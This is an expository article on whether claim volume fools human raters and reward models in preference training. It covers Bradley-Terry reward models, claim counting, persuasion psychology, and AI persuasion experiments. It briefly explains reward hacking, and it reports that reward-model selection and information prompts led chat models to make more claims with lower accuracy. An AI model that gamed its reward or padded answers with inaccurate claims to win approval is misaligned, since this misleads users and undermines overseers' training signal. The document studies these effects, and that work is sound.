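# Whether Claim Volume Fools Human Raters and Reward Models in Preference Training

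## Preference training and how claims are counted

Preference training is the stage of building a chat model in which developers optimise it to give answers that raters prefer. A rater, either a person or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers train the chat model on many thousands of these choices. An answer to a factual question may contain a dozen or more claims, each of which could be true or false, but the rater judges the answer as a whole. Raters may therefore favour answers that make more claims, whether or not the extra claims are true, and training may then produce models that do the same.

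### From votes to a trained model

The standard method of preference training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example questions and answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Next, human raters compare answers, and developers use the resulting preference pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

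Preference training uses comparisons mostly because people find it much easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one. However, each comparison provides little information. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. The label is also only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong.

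*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, includes a real preference pair. A user asked a chat model whether it knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and fuller. The label doesn't show which of these properties led the user to prefer it.

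### What the Bradley-Terry model can and cannot reveal

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this training is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature that is associated with winning after the regression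 accounts for the other features gets a positive weight, whatever the reason for the association.

With enough votes, the model can estimate how often A would beat B, which is about all there is to estimate. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) don't assume that true scores exist, and they identify the information in a set of comparisons as the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt. If some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, Bradley-Terry training recovers them in the limit; otherwise, training settles on the closest approximation that scores allow. No scores can reproduce a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons, and one can imagine accuracy deciding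 one pair and thoroughness the next.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score does not measure an answer's quality, let alone its truth. One answer can score two points higher than another when both are false. The formula also has no term for why one answer won.

More votes of the same kind don't fill that gap. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous two-way votes determine the overall direction of preference, but not whether a split comes from lasting differences between people, passing noise, or ties that the interface forced into a choice. Asking different questions helps separate these causes. Asking the same rater again reveals the lasting differences, and letting raters abstain reveals the ties. I think something similar holds for claim volume, as it does for any cause hidden behind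 a binary label.

Once the reward model exists, the policy trains against it. The usual objective is the average score of the policy's answers minus a penalty:

average r(answer) − τ × KL(policy, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, typically the model from the first step, and τ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect and an unrestrained policy may exploit its weaknesses. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure.

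Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a variation on the recipe that drops the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly to increase the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Its derivation assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, so any regularities in the votes still pass into the policy.

An AI judge is a general language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, usually because it costs far less than human raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, the judge picks the answer that better fits a written principle.

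A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. In it, "exactly five" is a hard rule, while clarity and avoiding needless detail are softer principles. Developers can also use rubric grades as rewards.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Here, a claim is one statement in an answer that someone could check and find true or false. Counting claims requires splitting the text. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, keeps splitting until no piece divides into smaller parts that could each be true or false. In its example, the phrase "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" yields five pieces: the motorcycle is blue, it is parked, it is next to the doors, the door is paint chipped, and "the doors are paint". The last piece is barely a claim,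 which shows that the procedure can be rough.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the notation. An answer makes T claims, of which S have the support of an evidence source. Its claim precision is

P = S / T

and its claim volume is simply T. "Supported" is not quite "true". If a claim is true but the search turns up no evidence for it, it counts against the answer exactly as a falsehood would.

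T itself is imprecise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half produced identical lists of claims. The differences probably come more from where the splitter divides the text than from invented claims. A manual check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one claim in 410 that misstated its source answer, and three claims that the splitter had missed. Where the text is divided affects S as well as T. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that statements with several parts, when left whole, tend to pass on evidence for only some of the parts. A coarse split can therefore hide errors that a finer one would expose.

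Claim counts also depend on whether irrelevant claims are included. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts only the supported ones. Other automatic claim checkers credit any claim supported by evidence, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found filler claims, which are true but do not help answer the question, in about two fifths of the long answers they examined.

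### Four claims or twelve

Suppose answer A makes 4 claims, all true, and answer B makes 12, of which 9 are true. A's claim precision is then 1 and B's is 0.75. B is fairly ordinary. The answers checked in *EAVer* (2026), a system that verifies long answers claim by claim, average about 13 claims, with 70.4% supported. Biographies by a small model can have much lower precision. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12 were supported.

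B has more true claims than A but also more false ones, so preferring B is not necessarily an error. Someone who wants background on a town before a visit may accept three mistakes to get five more true claims, but someone checking the dose of a medicine should not. A common metric, F1@K, accounts for how many facts the reader wants by setting a target of K supported claims. It computes recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims, and takes the harmonic mean of recall and precision. With a target of five claims, A scores 0.89 and B 0.86. Raising the target to six reverses the ranking, because A drops to 0.80 while B stays at 0.86.

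In real preference pairs, B would differ from A in other ways too. Twelve claims usually take more words than four, but hedges and repetition can also lengthen an answer without adding claims. Some researchers use "detail" to mean S, the number of supported claims, while in ordinary speech it also covers precision, as when an exact date replaces a year. Formatting can make a few claims look like many. Lambert contrasts two answers on how to sleep better, one a single sentence with three tips, the other with headings, lists and more than twice as much advice. A rater who prefers the second could be responding to the advice or to the layout. A citation link adds no claim to an answer and does not make a false claim true.

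Who asks the question can also confound estimates of what raters prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which medical experts ask niche questions, receive complex answers full of jargon, and also like such answers. A regression on votes that ignored who was voting would overestimate how much jargon makes people prefer an answer.

### Three explanations of a vote for B

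If raters favour B when length, formatting and citations are held equal, one explanation is that they infer a strong answer from the number of points without weighing them, a shortcut called the argument-count heuristic. Another is that they value the extra true information and accept the errors that come with it. A third is that they would penalise the errors heavily if they noticed them, but don't notice them.

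*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives similar possible explanations for length bias, the preference for longer answers that their quality does not explain. Raters may be rewarding informativeness, which correlates with length. They may simply like longer answers. Or they may fall back on "longer is better" when they are tired or cannot evaluate the content. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leans towards informativeness, on the grounds that an answer with more in it is more likely to contain what the rater wanted.

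Votes alone can't show why a rater prefers the response with more claims, as a toy calculation illustrates. Suppose response A makes 4 useful claims, all true, and response B makes 12, of which 3 are false. A strict rater gives one point for each useful claim that looks true and deducts three for each claim known to be false, so A scores 4. B scores 9 − 9 = 0 if the rater catches all three errors, 9 + 1 − 6 = 4 if the rater catches two, and 12 if the rater catches none. A rater who merely counts claims also prefers B by 12 to 4. This rater and the strict rater who misses every error therefore cast the same votes, and a reward model trained on either's votes will learn to reward responses for making more claims. A lenient rater who deducts only one point per error still prefers B by 6 to 4 after catching all three.

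To separate these raters one has to change the answers, or what the raters know about them.

| Change | Rater counts claims | Rater accepts errors for extra truths | Rater misses errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add filler claims to B | B gains | No gain | No gain |
| Make more of B's 12 claims false | No change | B loses support | Little change |
| Mark the false claims for the rater | Little change | B keeps its lead | B loses support |

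No single row is enough to distinguish all three raters. Making more claims false barely changes the judgment of either the rater who counts claims or the one who misses errors, and B may stay ahead for two different reasons after the errors are marked. The filler test and the marking test together distinguish all three, at least in pure cases like these.

In the filler test, adding claims also adds words, so the comparison answer should get an equal number of words with no claims in them, in the same layout. Researchers call such comparisons minimal pairs, in which one feature varies and the rest stay as constant as possible. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used them to study language models' own preferences among numbers and names. In that study, a regression on ordinary choices predicted the experimental win rates well, with correlations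 of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. That is encouraging for anyone who has votes but no experiment, but a number has far fewer features than a page of prose, so I would not expect the method to predict as well for answers.

One weakness of the marking test is that giving raters a list of errors strongly suggests to them that errors matter, so they may penalize B more than unprompted raters who had found the same mistakes. Giving raters more time to check, or using raters who know the subject, would test the same thing with less prompting.

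*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. Raters can probably say how many errors they would accept in exchange for five more facts. It is much less clear whether they can report that the number of points swayed them, since they may use this shortcut without noticing.

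## What psychology found about the number of arguments

Social psychologists were testing the argument-count heuristic long before chat models existed. In a typical persuasion experiment, students read a short text in favour of a proposal and then report how much they agree. The researchers vary how many arguments the text contains. An argument in these studies is a reason for a conclusion, and a single argument may contain several claims, so the results bear only indirectly on claim volume. But the researchers chose the arguments themselves, so they could vary the number and quality of arguments separately.

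### Three arguments or nine

In the best-known of these experiments, in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave 168 students a text arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive examination before graduating. A Japanese summary of the study, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), describes the design. Some students read that the examination would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The text contained either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. Afterwards the students rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

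Petty and Cacioppo sorted the arguments into strong and weak with a preliminary survey and matched the two sets on other features, such as how hard they were to understand. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) quotes one of each. The strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the examination. The weak one was that requiring graduate students but not undergraduates to take such examinations is like racial discrimination.

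Students who would never take the examination agreed more after nine arguments than after three, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. Nine weak arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones did. Students who would take the examination the next year found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine weak ones. Adding strong arguments raised their agreement, while adding weak ones lowered it.

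The uninvolved students could have applied the heuristic without following any of the arguments, since a glance at a page shows roughly how many points are on it. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, De Angelis and Cascio Rizzo, 2025) quotes Petty and Cacioppo's phrase for the rule, "the more arguments, the better", and a second explanation from their paper, that extra arguments persuade by giving people more to think about. The 1984 results suggest that both happen, in different readers.

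Petty and Cacioppo's general theory of such effects is the elaboration likelihood model, described in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration means careful thought about the information that bears on an issue, and its amount ranges from none to scrutiny of every argument. Towards the high end, people are persuaded by the central route. They relate the arguments to what they already know, and the balance of their favourable and unfavourable thoughts determines their attitude. Towards the low end, they are persuaded by the peripheral route, which means they respond to a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, without weighing the arguments. The model's main diagram includes the number of arguments among these cues.

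Careful thought takes ability as well as motivation. Someone who wants to get the answer right but doesn't understand the subject may also have to rely on cues. Petty and Cacioppo compare peripheral processing to guessing on a multiple-choice test. A student who doesn't care or doesn't know the material guesses from the position of the answers, on the theory that "a" is seldom correct.

Under the model, one variable can act as an argument, as a cue, or as an influence on how much people think. This is perhaps too flexible, because the model can accommodate almost any effect of number after the fact. The 1984 experiment is a fair test because the predictions about which readers would respond to number and which to quality were made in advance.

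### When more arguments are more evidence

An earlier experiment had found that the number of arguments affected the readers who should be least open to the heuristic. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (Chaiken, 1980) analysed the responses of 183 students who read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a three-term year. He gave either two or six arguments, and he made himself likable or unlikable by praising or insulting undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to form a sound opinion, while the others expected to discuss a different topic. The table shows how far their opinions moved towards the administrator's on a 15-point scale.

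| Reader expects to discuss the topic? | Speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likable | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| Yes | Unlikable | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| No | Likable | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| No | Unlikable | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions significantly more than two, while the speaker's likability made no significant difference. Among the other students, likability had a significant effect and the number of arguments did not. Chaiken explains this with what became the heuristic-systematic model. People process a message systematically when they work through its arguments, and heuristically when they apply a simple rule from experience, such as "people generally agree with people they like". Rules save effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expects people to work through the arguments when being right matters to them.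 On this account, the students who expected a discussion were persuaded more by six arguments because six contain more reasons than two.

The table supports only part of that explanation. More arguments helped in every row. Averaged over the two speakers, the four extra arguments added about 1.7 points for the involved students and 0.8 for the uninvolved students. Chaiken found no significant difference between these gains (p = .24, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time), so the experiment doesn't show that uninvolved students ignored the number of arguments. Most of the involved students' gain came from the unlikable speaker.

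Other measures suggest that the involved students used the content. They spent longer reading, and those who could recall more arguments tended to change their opinions more (a correlation of 0.26, against 0.06 for the uninvolved). But students who had read six arguments could write down only 2.8 of them on average a few minutes later. Chaiken conceded that the study gave better evidence of systematic processing than of the use of rules.

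Extra arguments can therefore persuade careful readers legitimately. Researchers can distinguish this from the heuristic only by varying the quality of the arguments as well as their number, as Petty and Cacioppo did and Chaiken did not.

### Length, prior knowledge and a null result

The elaboration likelihood model holds that people need both motivation and ability to evaluate arguments carefully. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, studied ability by comparing students who knew more and less about a subject. 120 students listed facts about preserving the environment and occasions when they had acted on the issue. One or two weeks later, they read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. Every version contained three arguments, either strong or weak. The long versions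 ran to about 160 words and the short ones to about half that, with essentially the same information.

Long messages persuaded the least knowledgeable third of the students more than short ones did. On a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean less support for preservation, this group averaged 4.92 after long strong arguments and 3.59 after short strong ones. The averages for weak arguments were 5.86 after long messages and 4.21 after short ones, so weak arguments were, if anything, more persuasive. Among the most knowledgeable third, length changed the averages by less than 0.2, and strong arguments averaged about 1.1 points higher than weak ones.

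Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn the rule "length implies strength" because, in their experience, compelling cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments. If so, the rule is often a good guide, but it fails when a writer produces length without strength. Some of what looks like counting in the 1984 experiment may also have been a response to length, since nine arguments normally take up more space than three.

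As in Chaiken's study, the direct test of whether the effect differed between groups was not significant (p < .17). Wood and colleagues also did not assign knowledge at random. Students who could list little about the environment may also have cared less about it, so the result may again partly reflect motivation.

A further experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments with three and found no effect of number on any measure, for either involved or uninvolved readers. It created high involvement by letting students vote on their own final examination questions, and those students reported more involvement. The arguments were of moderate quality, which might explain why adding more of them did nothing for involved readers, but the heuristic should still have moved uninvolved ones. The researchers suggested that the mention of a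 final examination had made everybody diligent. That is possible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and if a passing mention of an examination can stop readers from using the heuristic, then the heuristic is fairly fragile.

### Weak reasons that subtract

Careful readers can penalise an extra argument, which readers who only count arguments never do. According to Weaver and colleagues, a few experiments, including one that Friedrich and colleagues published in 1996, found that three strong arguments sometimes persuade more than the same three with three specious ones added. The 1996 experiment used the senior examination again, and the thoughts students listed suggested that their unfavourable reactions to the weak arguments offset their favourable reactions to the strong ones.

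A specious argument may make the speaker look foolish and lead readers to doubt the good arguments too. Weaver and colleagues tested whether milder reasons that are true and relevant do similar harm. They compared lists of ten reasons published by real organisations with versions containing only the strongest reasons. In the first study, 34 smokers read either all ten of a US government agency's reasons to quit or just the two most serious. The full list included minor benefits, such as better-smelling clothes, as well as serious ones, such as fewer heart attacks. Smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 3.90 for those who saw ten. Lists of reasons to vote and to attend a university showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

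Weaver and colleagues explain this with the difference between adding and averaging. If a list has n reasons with strengths s₁ to sₙ, an adding reader judges it by

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

and an averaging reader by

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

People who rated the smoking reasons one at a time gave the two strongest an average seriousness of 6.61 and the other eight 5.79. The full list therefore has a much higher sum than the two strongest alone, about 59.5 to 13.2, but a lower average, 5.95 to 6.61. Averaging the reasons is like scoring an answer by its claim precision, while adding them is like scoring it by the number of claims. An averaging reader would prefer the earlier answer with four true claims to the one with twelve claims, of which nine are true.

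In the exercise study, Weaver and colleagues found the effect only in students high in need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. These students expressed a stronger intention to exercise after three reasons than after ten (4.99 against 3.66), while students low in need for cognition showed a slight, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. That fits both dual-process models. However, the samples are small, fewer than one in ten of the students invited to the voting and exercise studies took part, and several of the key results barely reach significance. A stricter replication could easily find much smaller effects.

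### One process or two

In both the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, people process arguments and cues differently. The models differ somewhat over what belongs on the cue side, since the peripheral route in Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model also covers attitudes formed without any rule, through simple association with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division between arguments and cues. They argue that both are evidence, and that people reason from either in the same if-then way. One student might think the examination is a good idea if it would raise the university's rating, while another thinks it is probably a good idea if someone can come up with nine arguments for it. Both students are reasoning, and the second student's inference would be sensible in a world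 where bad proposals attract few arguments.

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the influence of a piece of evidence depends on how relevant it seems and how hard it is to use. In the classic experiments, the cues were usually short and simple while the arguments were long, so people who didn't want to make an effort used the cues. On their account, this difference in difficulty can produce the pattern without a switch between two kinds of processing.

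The disagreement matters for rating. If people count points only in a separate, careless mode of thinking, making raters care more should stop them from counting. But if the number of points is just another piece of evidence, and an easy one to use, a conscientious rater who can't check the claims may still rely on it.

In Chaiken's second experiment, eighty students read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. Among students for whom the topic was highly personally relevant, those who read one argument reported relying more on the rule of agreeing with people they like, averaging 10.30 on a 15-point scale against 7.25 for those who read five. Chaiken tentatively explained that one argument gave even motivated readers too little information to judge. A rater facing a dozen claims on an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position, because they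 have plenty of text but can assess little of it.

### How well the findings have held up

The result about quality has the most support. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) found that the quality of arguments mattered most when an issue was personally relevant, and the expertise of the source mattered most when it was not. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) notes that many later studies confirmed the claim about quality using Petty and Cacioppo's materials. But it objects that researchers had classified arguments as strong because test readers reacted favourably to them, so those arguments could be expected to persuade attentive readers.

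According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, the classic studies' idea of "quality" also mixed argument strength with argument valence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken explain in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that strength concerns how probable a proposal's effects are, and valence how desirable they are. Neither is the same as truth, so a false claim that the examination would double graduates' salaries could pass as a very strong argument. The involved students in 1984 could recognise poor reasons, but nobody tested whether they could recognise false ones.

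There is less evidence on the number of arguments. *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a meta-analysis by Stiff, pools studies of supporting information, a broader category than the number of arguments. Stiff favours an alternative to the elaboration likelihood model, based on Daniel Kahneman's idea that mental capacity expands with the demands of a task, which would let an involved reader attend to arguments and cues at once. The pooled results supported two of Stiff's hypotheses about how involvement and knowledge change the effects of arguments and cues.

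Involvement, or having a personal stake in the topic, has not reliably made people read without bias. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes earlier tests as having "somewhat unstable results". Its own experiments gave some support to the view that a stake has this effect only when readers have few existing ideas about the topic. Knowledge may therefore keep readers from being impressed by length but still bias them in other ways.

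In five recent studies of companies' social media posts, Pozharliev and colleagues found that listing more product attributes increased engagement and the intention to buy for practical products, but not for products people buy for pleasure. They argue that people approach practical products more analytically, which would make the result closer to Chaiken's than to Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 result. Yet they also attribute it partly to people inferring that more arguments are better than fewer, so it is still difficult to tell whether additional arguments persuade through their content or because their number serves as a cue.

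### From judging a proposal to judging an answer

The theories predict that the number of arguments will mislead people most when they have little motivation, knowledge or time. The 1984 experiment supports the prediction about motivation, and Wood and colleagues' study gives some support to the one about knowledge. None of these experiments limited reading time. The prediction about time is an inference from the elaboration likelihood model, in which distraction is one of the factors that reduce people's ability to think about a message. Hurry plausibly has the same effect. A paid rater with a long queue of unfamiliar questions may meet all three conditions.

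However, the students in these experiments reported their attitude to a proposal, while a rater judges the quality of a text. A person may find an essay well argued and still reject its conclusion. Wood and colleagues measured both attitude and perceived quality, asking students to rate how strong, careful, convincing and fair the message was on 15-point scales. The least knowledgeable group rated the strong messages 10.61 when long and 10.42 when short, and the weak messages 6.84 when long and 5.95 when short. These students could tell strong arguments from weak ones when asked directly, and length had no significant effect on their ratings, although it had changed their opinions. This is some reason to expect raters to do better than the persuasion results suggest.

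The experiment is weak evidence about how raters judge a chat model's answers. Its weak messages relied on support such as the opinions of a friend's father, whereas a false claim in a chat model's answer usually looks just like a true one. Students also rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long (p = .05), and a rater who can't check an answer may well rely on how expert it sounds.

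The students also read only one text each, whereas raters usually see two at once, which could make the number of arguments more influential. Weaver and colleagues showed another 34 people both antismoking lists and asked which would persuade more people to quit, and 88% chose the list of ten. Similarly, 83% of 51 University of Michigan students would have put all ten reasons to attend the university in an advertisement instead of only the best one. Weaver and colleagues conclude that people add when they present information and average when they evaluate it. But the people who chose between the antismoking lists, unlike the smokers, also saw both versions, so they could see that the longer list contained everything in the shorter one and more. If they preferred the longer list because they could compare the two, and not because they were in the role of campaign designer, raters may reward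 extra claims that would have weakened the same answer if they had read it alone.

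## Experiments that count the claims in AI persuasion

In the classic persuasion experiments, students read a fixed text, and nobody counted its claims or checked whether they were true. Newer experiments do both. Since December 2024, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities have had chat models argue about politics with tens of thousands of people. Software then extracts the checkable claims from the transcripts. The experiments still measure changes of opinion, but researchers can now compare those changes with the number and accuracy of the claims.

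### Eight ways to argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants in the treatment group rated a policy stance on three 0–100 scales before and after chatting for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between the two groups' average final ratings. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 stances. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of different people at 42,357.

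The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract checkable claims from all 668,823 of the models' messages, which yielded 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. The share of accurate claims is therefore close to claim precision. Two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with the automated counts at 0.87, and their accuracy scores with the automated scores at 0.84. This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o and contained at most about ten claims each.

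Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The table shows how each prompt performed in the third experiment, which used four commercial models.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Average final attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Debate: argue as members of parliament do | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
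| Norms: show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Basic: be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Deep canvassing: ask and listen first | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's values | 2.1 | 69.9 |

Across the three experiments, the information prompt had the largest average effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The correlation between a prompt's average number of claims and its persuasiveness was 0.77, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were so few prompts. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of agreement.

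Extra claims seem to add less persuasion once there are already many. In the second conversation of the first experiment, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.65 more points of agreement, or about 0.4 points per extra claim. In the third experiment, it produced 17.5 more claims and 2.8 more points, or about 0.16 per extra claim. The two experiments used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

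The norms prompt nearly tripled the number of claims relative to the basic prompt, but people ended up agreeing slightly less (by 0.91 points, p = .049). This doesn't fit well with the idea that volume alone persuades. Many of those claims were presumably about who else supports the policy, which is a weak reason to support it.

Random assignment shows that the prompts caused the differences in persuasion, but not that the number of claims did, because the prompts also changed many other things. For example, a model that follows the deep canvassing prompt makes few claims, but it also spends the early turns asking questions.

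Hackenburg and colleagues also analyzed every combination of model, training method and prompt. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between these combinations, and 75% among models that commercial developers had already trained for chat.

### More claims, and more of them wrong

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. Accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the third experiment, made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Its accuracy was 62% under the information prompt and 78% otherwise. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate under the information prompt, falling from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

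Hackenburg and colleagues then used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones in a highly persuasive conversation, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation. Because the number of accurate claims more than tripled, the extra persuasion could have come entirely from true information.

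One condition tested whether falsehoods themselves persuade. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt (a difference of −0.73 points, p = .157). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much about the effect of falsehood. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was held constant, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making more claims.

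### Using a reward model to pick replies

The second and third experiments also included what Hackenburg and colleagues call persuasion post-training, which means adapting a finished chat model to persuade better. They tried two methods. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the other method, they trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be given the conversation so far. At each turn the chat model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment, and the person saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

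| Method | Change in claims per conversation | Change in accurate share (percentage points) | Change in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +1.15 | −2.22 | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.42 | +4.89 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model, commercial models, third experiment | +0.32 (p = .054) | −0.30 (not significant) | +0.80 |

For the Llama models, a reward model trained on people's reactions favoured replies with more claims and slightly lower accuracy. It also made the small 8-billion-parameter Llama about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect on commercial models was smaller, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

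Extra claims probably explain only a small part of the reward model's effect on persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would yield about 0.35 points of persuasion, or 15% of the actual gain. Most of the improvement must have come from which claims the replies made or how they made them, unless the claims that the reward model selects are far more persuasive than average.

This reward model also differs from those in ordinary preference training because it learned to predict changes in attitude rather than raters' preferences, and it only selected among replies that the chat model was already likely to write. Training the chat model against the same reward could push it further from its usual behaviour.

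### Debaters against a slowed-down AI

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much the same method to compare AI and human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI models, which were given the information prompt from the 2025 study, were more persuasive than every human group.

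In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also added a constrained AI, which had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to reply.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion relative to unconstrained AI (points) |
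|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3.0 | −6.0 |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. Under the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

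Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, predicted persuasion with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² was 0.75 when they counted only accurate claims. When they included both claims and words in one statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, so length alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

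### How much the claims explain

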